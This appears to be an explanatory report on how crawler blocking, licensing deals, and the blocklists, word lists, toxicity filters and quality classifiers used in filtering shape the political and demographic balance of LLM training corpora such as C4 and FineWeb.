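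Dewey Square Group checked the rules that 153 US news and political outlets set for 27 AI crawlers. According to PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), center-left outlets had the strictest rules and were less than 40% accessible, while far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible. Sites with a "very low" factual rating were about 90% accessible, compared with less than 50% for highly factual sites. These percentages appear to be shares of permissions, although the announcement calls them shares of "data." An outlet that blocked half of the 27 crawlers would therefore count as about 50% accessible. The percentages don't measure how much text a crawler could copy.

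The two studies found nearly the same blocking rate among right-leaning sites. In one, about 32% of center-left sites blocked specific crawlers, roughly eight times the conservative rate, so the latter was about 4%. In the other, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.1% of right-leaning outlets blocked GPTBot.

The two studies probably disagree about the left mostly because they categorize outlets differently. MBFC has a "Left-Center" rating between "Left" and "Least Biased." Dewey Square Group reports on center-left outlets separately, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use only left, neutral and right, and don't say where they put Left-Center outlets. If they counted them as neutral, both studies could be right, with mainstream center-left outlets blocking AI crawlers a great deal and more partisan left-wing outlets blocking them much less.

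A larger study, *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), supports this reading. It followed 8,082 outlets with MBFC ratings and kept Left-Center as a separate category. By December 2025, 2,613 of the outlets had at some point blocked the crawlers that ChatGPT uses for search or user requests. Least Biased and Left-Center outlets were 52% of the sample but at least 75% of the outlets that blocked each AI platform. These figures imply that at least 46% of outlets in these two categories had blocked ChatGPT, compared with at most 17% of the others. The study doesn't count blocks of GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but publishers that block search crawlers usually block training crawlers too.

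The choice of outlets also affects the results. The 153 outlets were presumably chosen for their prominence in US politics, and popular sites block crawlers more often. A list of 3,668 outlets will contain many more small left-wing sites that never edited their robots.txt file. Averaging over 27 crawlers rather than counting one also gives more weight to publishers that block a long list of crawlers by name.

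A corpus without mainstream newspapers and magazines would lose much of what Democrats read and less of what Republicans follow, even if it kept every left-wing activist site.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the average slant of the outlets still open to each platform, weighted by each outlet's 2022 search traffic. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the average moved right as outlets blocked them, but it stayed between −0.5 and +0.2 on a scale from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Blocking has removed many centrist and center-left outlets, but it has not made the news available to ChatGPT mostly right-wing.

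### How FineWeb changed between 2020 and 2025

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured whether the mix of text in FineWeb had changed. They compared its first release from 2020 with one from 2025, each containing more than 170 billion tokens. They don't calculate all their percentages from the same total, and they don't state some of the totals. The table gives the most plausible reading.

| Source of the text | Share of what | 2020 | 2025 |
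|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan domains, left and right together | Tokens from domains with an audience score | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Right-wing outlets, by MBFC rating | Tokens from outlets with an MBFC rating | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Left-wing outlets, by MBFC rating | Tokens from outlets with an MBFC rating | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Highly factual outlets, by MBFC rating | All tokens in the release | 0.46% | 0.26% |

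The percentages must be shares of different totals, because highly factual outlets, which are a large part of MBFC's list, supply under half a percent of the tokens in the last row. If they supply so little, right-wing outlets could not supply a fifth of everything in FineWeb. The 27.7% is also very unlikely to be a share of the whole corpus, since the thousand largest sites of any kind together held only 8% of the tokens in C4. These figures therefore don't show that nearly a third of FineWeb is hyperpartisan.

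Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report much higher growth rates when comparing the periods before and after 2023. In relative terms, the share of hyperpartisan left domains rose 54.6% and that of hyperpartisan right domains rose 43.5%, while the share of balanced domains fell 11.3%. If these three groups make up the whole, the hyperpartisan share must have been about a fifth before 2023 and a little over a quarter afterward. A fifth is well below the 27.7% for 2020, so the two comparisons evidently cover different releases. The rise from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of 12%, is the safer figure because both endpoints are known.

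A rough calculation shows whether blocking could have caused a rise of that size. Suppose that in 2020 balanced domains supplied 72.3% of the tokens and hyperpartisan ones 27.7%. Now remove 18.5% of the balanced text and about 7.2% of the hyperpartisan text, which are the shares of domains that block GPTBot (the pattern for CCBot is similar). The hyperpartisan share becomes

(27.7 × 0.928) / (27.7 × 0.928 + 72.3 × 0.815) ≈ 30.4%

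The actual figure in 2025 was 31.0%. Blocking could therefore explain most of the change, if the sites that block supplied about as much text as the others in their group. But the match may be a coincidence, because over five years some sites publish more, others close, and the pages Common Crawl takes from each site change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking was the cause. Following individual sites through successive snapshots, before and after they blocked CCBot, would be a better test.

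The left and right both gained share in FineWeb between 2020 and 2025 by MBFC's ratings, and the right gained slightly more. FineWeb had 1.02 tokens from right-wing outlets for each token from left-wing ones in 2020, and 1.11 in 2025. Both ratios are close to even, and the larger shift was away from centrist outlets.

Such a change could affect which associations a model learns. In sentences from hyperpartisan left domains, "immigrant" appeared unusually often with "Republicans" and "detention", while in those from hyperpartisan right domains it appeared unusually often with "illegal" and "Trump". "Transgender" appeared with "rights" on the left and with "children" and "school" on the right. More text from both sides would give a model more examples of each vocabulary, which might help it understand partisans, but fewer examples of how less partisan outlets write.

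### Who gets licensing deals

A publisher that blocks crawlers can still sell its text. By May 2024, OpenAI had signed agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider. It had just announced a five-year deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. Tani described these partners as ranging from center-left to center-right, and found that the deals left out more partisan outlets. Neil Patel, the publisher of The Daily Caller, accused AI companies of "ignoring news outlets trusted by half of America." The Daily Wire had received no inquiries. But the left-leaning HuffPost had not been offered a deal either, and three left-leaning sites, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, were suing OpenAI over the use of their articles.

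The complaint is partly out of date. *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* (Ponsford, 2025) lists Fox News, The Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner among Meta's new partners, along with CNN, USA Today and Le Monde. The Daily Caller had a contract about eighteen months after it complained of being excluded. However, Meta announced the deals as a source of up-to-date material for its assistant's answers, which doesn't establish that it may also train models on the articles.

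By July 2026, FT Strategies had counted 30 publicly known AI or AI-search relationships between publishers and technology companies. Confidential agreements would add to that number. Small outlets, whatever their politics, are probably still the least likely to be paid, because negotiating a contract costs a company about as much for a small archive as for a large one.

Licensing deals make robots.txt a poor guide to which text a particular company has. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the German tabloid Bild and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while excluding other AI crawlers. OpenAI could therefore train on text from these papers that is missing from recent open corpora. By contrast, the Associated Press blocks GPTBot despite an agreement with OpenAI, and USA Today blocks Meta's crawlers despite a partnership with Meta. FT Strategies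 points out that such publishers may deliver their articles through a private feed or archive instead.

Whether licensing deals offset the effect of blocking depends on how much licensed text AI companies use for training, which they don't disclose. PSG Consulting argues that the deals don't correct the tilt, because conservative text can enter the data through both crawling and contracts, while blocked center-left text can enter only through contracts. But the amount of text matters more than the number of routes, and a licensed archive can hold decades of articles, including ones that a crawler never reached.

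### Does less crawling mean less text in the corpus?

Blocking Common Crawl in robots.txt stops future visits but doesn't remove pages already in its archive. Playwire, an advertising technology company, notes that a publisher that blocked Common Crawl in 2024 "did not un-scrape their 2019 journalism." Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier judged most educational, and found that more than 20% of its tokens from before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages.

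Older text dilutes the tilt considerably. If a corpus drew equally from ten years, with a hyperpartisan share of 27.7% in the first nine and 31.0% in the last, the average share would be 28.0%. The model would still learn about the newest events from the most tilted year, so any effect should appear first in its answers about recent politics. The dilution will weaken as new corpora include more years of blocking.

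Publishers are also trying to restrict access to the older copies. Playwire reports that a news industry group has formally asked Common Crawl to remove them. According to *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI* (2026), The Guardian, The New York Times, the Financial Times and USA Today have decided to end the Internet Archive's access to their pages, partly so they can sell their back catalogs to AI companies. If these efforts succeed, future open corpora could lose mainstream journalism from before 2023 as well.

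Crawlers that ignore robots.txt make a corpus less tilted, since they also collect the mainstream outlets that try to block them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* reports that 13% of requests from AI bots ignored it in the second quarter of 2025. *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits* points out that a company can also pay an intermediary to copy a site that blocks the company's own crawler. The tilt from blocking should therefore be clearest in corpora collected by crawlers that obey robots.txt, including the open corpora that researchers can inspect.

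Many sites also forbid AI training or automated copying in their terms of service but not in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by Longpre and colleagues, which found that robots.txt restricted about 5% of the text in C4, while terms of service restricted 45%. A crawler that checks only robots.txt will copy most of the text restricted by terms of service. If courts or new laws required developers to follow those terms too, training data would lose far more text. The 45% covers sites of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the loss would fall more heavily on the left, the right or the center.

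Advocates sometimes skip all these steps. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, by the co-head of the media reform group Free Press, cites the Dewey Square Group report as showing that language models train disproportionately on right-leaning and inaccurate sources. The report covers the rules for crawlers and was written without access to the models' training data.

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, raises a different objection in Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers*. He argues that developers filter and weight what they collect, and that if researchers can identify untrustworthy sites from a public list, developers can remove them. They could certainly do this for a few hundred misinformation sites. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured FineWeb, its hyperpartisan share had risen even though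 its makers had already filtered the data. Filters also can't restore a newspaper that the crawler never copied.

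## What do site lists, word lists and toxicity filters remove?

Developers run harm filters on crawled pages to keep pornography, abuse and dangerous material out of a corpus. These filters can also remove political text by accident. The best-studied example is C4's word list, which removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The studies below didn't classify the removed text as left or right, so we can only infer how harm filters affect political balance.

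An invented post shows how the main kinds of filter differ. Someone on a county politics forum writes, "I can live with the new property tax, but that form is a pain in the ass." The opinion is mild, and the language is a little coarse. The post and the 60 others in its thread are all on one web page.

### Site blocklists

A site blocklist is a list of domains. Software checks each page's address, not its text, and drops the page if its domain is on the list.

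RefinedWeb and FineWeb both use a site list from Université Toulouse Capitole. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes another web corpus, explains that schools typically use the list to control internet access and that both people and software add sites to it. The list has dozens of categories, and each developer decides which to use. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) names the ten used for RefinedWeb. The table compares some of these with categories RefinedWeb did not use, whose sizes come from an October 2024 copy of Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017).

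| Category | Entries | Part of RefinedWeb's blocklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography and other adult sites | 4,516,478 | Yes |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 | Yes |
| Dating | 3,829 | Yes |
| Hate and racism | 390 | Yes |
| Online chat | 244 | Yes |
| Press | 4,574 | No |
| Blogs | 1,485 | No |
| Fake news | 1,085 | No |
| Social networks | 704 | No |
| Forums | 225 | No |

RefinedWeb blocks some hate sites and chat sites, but it doesn't block forums or social networks as categories. Adult sites make up 99% of its blocklist. The hate category probably includes some white supremacist forums, but Penedo and colleagues don't name the sites in it. Whether the category includes a large forum such as Stormfront matters more than how many sites it contains.

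A platform can also be listed for a reason unrelated to its politics. The adult lists cover some social networks where users post pornography. If 4chan is listed for its pornographic boards, the filter removes its political board too.

The university's list also contains mistakes. When Penedo and colleagues tried it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They then inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and removed the domains listed by mistake. There were fewer than 100 of these, but they included blogging platforms and accounted for a large part of the matches. A developer who skipped this check could lose every political blog on a popular host, the kind of host that Common Crawl's crawler covers best.

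RefinedWeb also drops pages because of words in their addresses. One match is enough for "porn" or "xxx", but milder words such as "sex" and "webcam" require at least two matches. An article on same-sex marriage with "sex" in its address therefore stays, but a report on a law requiring age checks would apparently be dropped if its address contained "porn-age-check-law".

RefinedWeb also excludes Reddit, along with Wikipedia and several other sources that developers often add separately. Its makers did this to avoid duplicates, not because they considered Reddit harmful. A developer who trains on RefinedWeb alone gets none of Reddit's political discussions.

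FineWeb's documentation is less specific about the blocklist. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write only that they used it "to remove adult content", so it is unclear whether they also blocked hate and chat sites. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, starts with the same step. FineWeb's makers describe no obscene-word list or toxicity classifier, and warn that a significant number of toxic documents remain.

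The tax post would pass these site filters, unless its forum happened to be on the list.

### Word lists and the audit of C4

C4 drops any page that contains a word from a list of obscene words published by Shutterstock, a stock photo company. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. "Ass" is on the list, so the tax post would cause C4 to drop its whole thread, including the 60 other posts.

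Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the effect of C4's word list by building the corpus with and without it. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

Long pages are at greater risk because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a listed word and that these words are scattered at random (both are simplifications). A page of n tokens then survives with probability

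0.9999ⁿ

which is 96% for a 400-token article and 37% for a 10,000-token thread. A forum thread is often long and has many authors, so one person's swearing can remove everyone else's argument. A newspaper with an editor who cuts obscenities faces much less risk, whatever its politics.

Much of the removed text wasn't obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters contained pages on science, medicine, law and politics. Because "sex" is on the list, C4 excludes any page that mentions sex education, sex trafficking or sex discrimination, whatever the author's position.

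C4's word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage, including debates over legislation. The list would have removed arguments from both supporters and opponents, so it reduced C4's coverage of the debate without necessarily favoring either side.

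To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets to capture how word use varied with the racial and ethnic makeup of a place. The model assigned each page to its most likely variety of English.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the word list | Share of pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
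| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These labels describe the language of a page, not the race of its author. An article by a Black journalist in standard newspaper English would usually be labeled White-aligned. The model may also be less accurate on web pages than on tweets.

The word list explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little African American English. If the 42% that the list removed had stayed, the dialect would make up about 0.11% of C4 instead of 0.07%. Most of the shortage arose before this filtering, perhaps because people use the dialect more in speech and on social media than on the pages that Common Crawl copies. The loss was still large for any community that writes this way, and Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

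### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how toxic a text is, usually from 0 to 1, instead of looking for single words. Researchers train it on thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or not, and it learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. The developer then picks a threshold and removes any text that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more abuse, but also more harmless text.

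If a classifier gives the tax post a score of 0.6, a developer with a threshold of 0.8 would keep it, and a second developer with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. If the classifier scored the whole thread at once, the 60 other posts might lower the score enough for the second developer to keep the post too.

Classifiers can also catch abuse that contains no obscene words. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate a set of posts, including "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". C4's word list would presumably keep this post and remove the one about the tax form, while a good toxicity classifier would remove this post and keep the other.

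How well a classifier does this depends on its labels. Researchers often ask a few people about each comment and combine their answers into one label, which leaves any disagreement out of the classifier's training data. If three of five people call the tax post toxic, it is labeled toxic. Replacing one of those three with someone who doesn't mind swearing would flip the label.

### Comparing the filters on the same text

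In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They searched the pages for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and found about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then ran the filters on the text around these names and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

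| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
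| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed far less here than from C4, mainly because Stranisci and Hardmeier dropped only the sentence with the listed word. Under that rule, the tax post would lose its one sentence and the rest of the thread would stay. A developer who wants to remove obscenities but keep political discussion could therefore save a lot of text by filtering individual sentences, although this may make threads harder to follow.

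Every word list and toxicity classifier had its highest removal rate for mentions of one of the two groups of women. Pornography partly explains this, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in removed sentences but wasn't among the top five in the full samples. The filters had little effect on the overall gender balance. The Shutterstock filter, for example, reduced women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%.

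The filters don't seem to have disproportionately removed sentences that name politicians. Politician was the second most common occupation among Western men named in the full samples, but the fourth most common among those named in removed sentences. Among post-colonial women, it ranked second in the full samples and outside the top five in removed sentences. These are rankings rather than removal rates, and Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't record the politicians' parties.

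The choice of filter matters because the filters often disagree. Perspective API, a widely used commercial system, flagged 459 sentences, while profanity-check flagged 2,155 and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged.

The two word lists differ just as much. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches were sexual or vulgar words such as "porn", "nude" and "ass". The Hatebase list, an edited dictionary of hate speech, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Filtering with the Hatebase list would keep the tax post but could remove a sentence from a history of slavery.

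Quality classifiers, which keep text that resembles a chosen reference source, left most toxic text in place. The classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The share of flagged sentences would therefore be about a quarter larger after the OpenWebText filter than before it (69.3/55 ≈ 1.26). Some of these sentences are harmless, since a single mention of "sex" was enough for a flag. But a developer who relies on a quality classifier to remove abuse will probably keep most of it and lose a lot of other text.

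Outsiders can rarely tell which harm filters commercial developers use. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mention no method for filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data. In Gemini's report, the developers say only that they filter according to their own policies. All these models are at least two years old, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers were disclosing less over time.

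### Do harm filters remove more from the left or the right?

Sap and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by studying how people's politics affect the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Conservatives tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44) and posts with swearing as more offensive (0.17). Squaring these correlations shows that political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation in the racism ratings and 3% in the offensiveness ratings.

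In Sap and colleagues' second study, which was closer to how researchers usually collect training labels, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Political leaning was not significantly linked to ratings of anti-Black posts this time, although people who scored high on a measure of racist beliefs still rated those posts as less offensive.

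If these patterns carry over to training, a classifier trained on conservative raters' labels would remove more swearing and African American English, and perhaps fewer racist posts, than one trained on liberal raters' labels. Sap and colleagues report that some makers of hate speech datasets have deliberately chosen liberal raters. A classifier trained on those datasets could remove more right-wing text, but only if such text contains more of what these raters object to. The study did not test this, because it measured how people rate posts and not what they write.

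Sap and colleagues also ran a small test of Perspective API on the 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, its scores matched the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs slightly better than those of other people (correlations of 0.29 and 0.17). Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them was just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, filtering with Perspective would leave more anti-Black posts in a corpus than many raters would want. This is some evidence against the idea that toxicity classifiers only enforce liberal standards, but it comes from one version of one classifier.

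The other filters may shift the political balance in either direction, though this is inferred from what they target. A site list with a hate category probably removes more text from the far right than from the far left. C4's word list removed much of the text in African American English, and since Black Americans mostly vote for Democrats, it may have removed more text by Democrats than by Republicans.

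Filtering probably has little effect on the overall balance between left-leaning and right-leaning text. If a corpus starts with equal amounts of each, and a filter removes 10% of one and 5% of the other, the side that lost more still makes up 48.6% of what remains. A single community can lose a much larger share of its text. A forum where people swear in nearly every thread could disappear from C4 almost completely, even if its members hold moderate views.

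Researchers could measure the word list's effect directly, because Dodge and colleagues released C4 with and without that filter. They could count the pages each site lost, then compare sites with Democratic and Republican audiences using the scores that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied to FineWeb.

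## Whose writing do quality classifiers prefer?

Quality classifiers give higher scores to pages that resemble text a developer considers good. In tests on American writing, they scored professional news higher, along with student newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Student newspapers from Republican-voting counties scored slightly lower. No study seems to have tested whether a classifier scores a conservative article lower than a liberal one of similar style and subject.

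### How developers train a quality classifier

The developer collects two sets of text: positive examples and ordinary crawled pages. A program then learns which words and phrases are more common in one set than in the other. When OpenAI built such a classifier for GPT-3 in 2020, the positive examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The classifier was a logistic regression, which scores a page by the formula

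s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here b is a constant, each x measures how often a particular word or phrase occurs on the page, and each w is a weight learned in training. Words typical of the positive examples move the score s toward 1, and words typical of ordinary crawled pages move it toward 0. The formula has no term for the author's identity or the truth of the text.

OpenAI then kept pages partly at random. Under its rule, a page with score s had a 1/(2 − s)⁹ chance of being kept, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. A few pages quite unlike the positive examples therefore got in.

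Later developers chose different examples and rules. The table combines descriptions from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) and *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025).

| Classifier | What it learns from | Which pages stay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | A random selection that favors high scores |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Pages that the classifier labels as similar to cited ones |
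| DCLM (2024) | Mostly conversations with GPT-4 | The highest-scoring pages |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Ratings by a language model, from 0 to 5 | Pages that score 3 or above |

DCLM is an open project for comparing ways of choosing training data. Its classifier also learned from ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had one of Meta's Llama 3 models rate the educational value of 450,000 pages. Running that model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a much smaller one to imitate its ratings. Discarding pages that score below 3 removes about 92% of FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. C4's word list, by comparison, removed 21% of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, for instance in the training data of the open model described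 in *Apertus* (2025).

Developers accept such losses because the remaining text produces better test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text and gave them nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was 51.6% without a quality classifier, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1% with DCLM's. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that such classifiers help by removing bad text, and that the remaining text doesn't closely resemble the positive examples.

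Style affects the scores too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages originally scored 2 or lower but passed the cutoff of 3 after rewriting. Rewriting may also have tidied up some messy pages, so the change in tone may not explain the whole rise. Still, a political argument probably has a better chance of staying in the filtered data if it is written in an encyclopedic style.

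### How a cutoff widens a small gap

Suppose two groups each publish 100 pages, and a classifier scores each page from 0 to 5. Group A's pages average 2.4 and group B's average 1.9. The table shows how many of these invented pages would be kept at each cutoff.

| Lowest score kept | Pages from A | Pages from B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 44% |
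| 3 | 45 | 28 | 38% |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 29% |

The difference in average scores never changes, but B's share shrinks as the cutoff rises, because few of its pages have very high scores. A cutoff that removes only the worst pages would leave the two groups nearly equal. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring few percent of the web could lose most of a community's writing even if its average score is slightly lower.

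### High-school newspapers

Researchers can find out whose writing scores lower only if they know something about the writers' backgrounds. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in newspapers from 1,410 American high schools. They matched each school to data on its ZIP code and county, then scored the articles with their own replica of GPT-3's classifier.

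Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, as did larger schools. When Gururangan and colleagues separated these influences statistically, each was modest. The average score rose by one percentage point, or 0.01, with any one of these differences:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the local adults holding a college degree
- local home values twice as high

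Under GPT-3's random rule, an article that scores 0.21 is about 5% more likely to stay in the data than one that scores 0.20. The differences add up for a school that is rural, poor and in an area with few graduates. But the measured characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Gururangan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Donald Trump's share of the county's 2016 vote included. A school in a county where Trump won 70% scored about 4.6 percentage points lower than a similar school in a county where he won 30%. GPT-3's rule would be about a fifth less likely to keep an article that scored 0.200 than one that scored 0.246.

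They doubt that parents' politics explains how students write, and consider wealth and geography more plausible explanations. Republican counties tend to be rural, and rural population and home values no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included vote share. The study therefore doesn't show that the classifier penalizes conservative opinions. Filtering still makes writing from Republican areas scarcer in a corpus, whatever the reason for the low scores. Students are also a poor stand-in for adults who write about politics, so the size of the effect may be quite different on partisan sites or forums.

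Subject had a much larger effect than geography. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Under GPT-3's rule, an article that scores 0.55 is about seven times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.20. Longer pieces also scored higher, while pieces with "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The invented forum post about the property-tax form would score higher because of its subject but lower because it is short and personal.

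High scores didn't indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference in their scores. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. A classifier that counts words can detect that an article sounds like news, but it can't check the claims.

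The scores matched literary and academic judgments poorly as well. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Across 12,100 essays from an English exam, the assigned question predicted the quality score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and essays on whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05.

### Website owners' descriptions of themselves

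Lucy and colleagues tested more filters on a wider range of authors. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners say who they are, and randomly sampled one other page from each site. They ran ten filters on the sampled pages: four quality classifiers, a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, a set of simple rules about features such as length and repetition, and four programs that detect English.

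For each classifier, they calculated which sites would remain after keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and which would be lost after removing only the bottom-scoring 10%. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to the site owner's occupation, it would keep about 10% of every occupational group in the first case and remove about 10% in the second. The table gives the two most extreme occupations in each case.

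| Positive examples | Kept most often in the top 10% | Removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
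| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

These preferences follow from the classifiers' training examples. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average, and the classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations removed 21% of pages by people who call themselves "mommy".

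No religious or political role was among the ten whose pages each classifier removed most. The GPT-3-style classifier put an unusually high 32% of atheists' pages in its top 10%. But one of the English detectors put 32% of Christians' pages in its top 10%, compared with 31% of missionaries' and 28% of atheists'. The study doesn't identify party supporters, so it can't show how Republicans' and Democrats' pages would rank.

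The GPT-3-style classifier ranked personal sites higher than one might expect. It placed 15% of individuals' pages in its top 10%, compared with 8% of organizations' pages. Many of the organizations' pages were short or sold products. The result is encouraging for political bloggers who write at length.

Several filters scored sites from Asia lower than sites from any other world region. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. Lucy and colleagues didn't compare regions within the United States.

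### African American Language

C4's word list removed pages in African American English at a high rate. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which calls the dialect African American Language, tested whether newer filters do the same. Its sixteen filters included quality classifiers, a toxicity classifier, an English detector and language models that rate text directly. The study ran each filter on equal numbers of web pages that a dialect classifier had labeled African American and White-aligned.

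Thirteen of the sixteen filters gave lower average scores to the pages labeled African American. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text.

The dialect labels are a serious weakness of this test. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language to check a sample from C4. Among pages that the dialect classifier had labeled with more than 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers, so some filters may have been penalizing junk. This could also explain the surprising result for Wikipedia, since a page full of musicians' names looks somewhat like a Wikipedia article about music.

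A second test used recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics, whose origins were better known. Eleven of the sixteen filters scored the conversations highest. But this test had no comparison with White speakers, so it can't show whether the filters disadvantage genuine African American speech.

The same dialect classifier labels about 0.03% of the documents in the finished FineWeb corpus as African American Language, and about 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. Even if most of the labeled pages are junk, a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would get very little text in the dialect, and so very little political discussion by people who write in it.

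### Politics, comments and news after filtering

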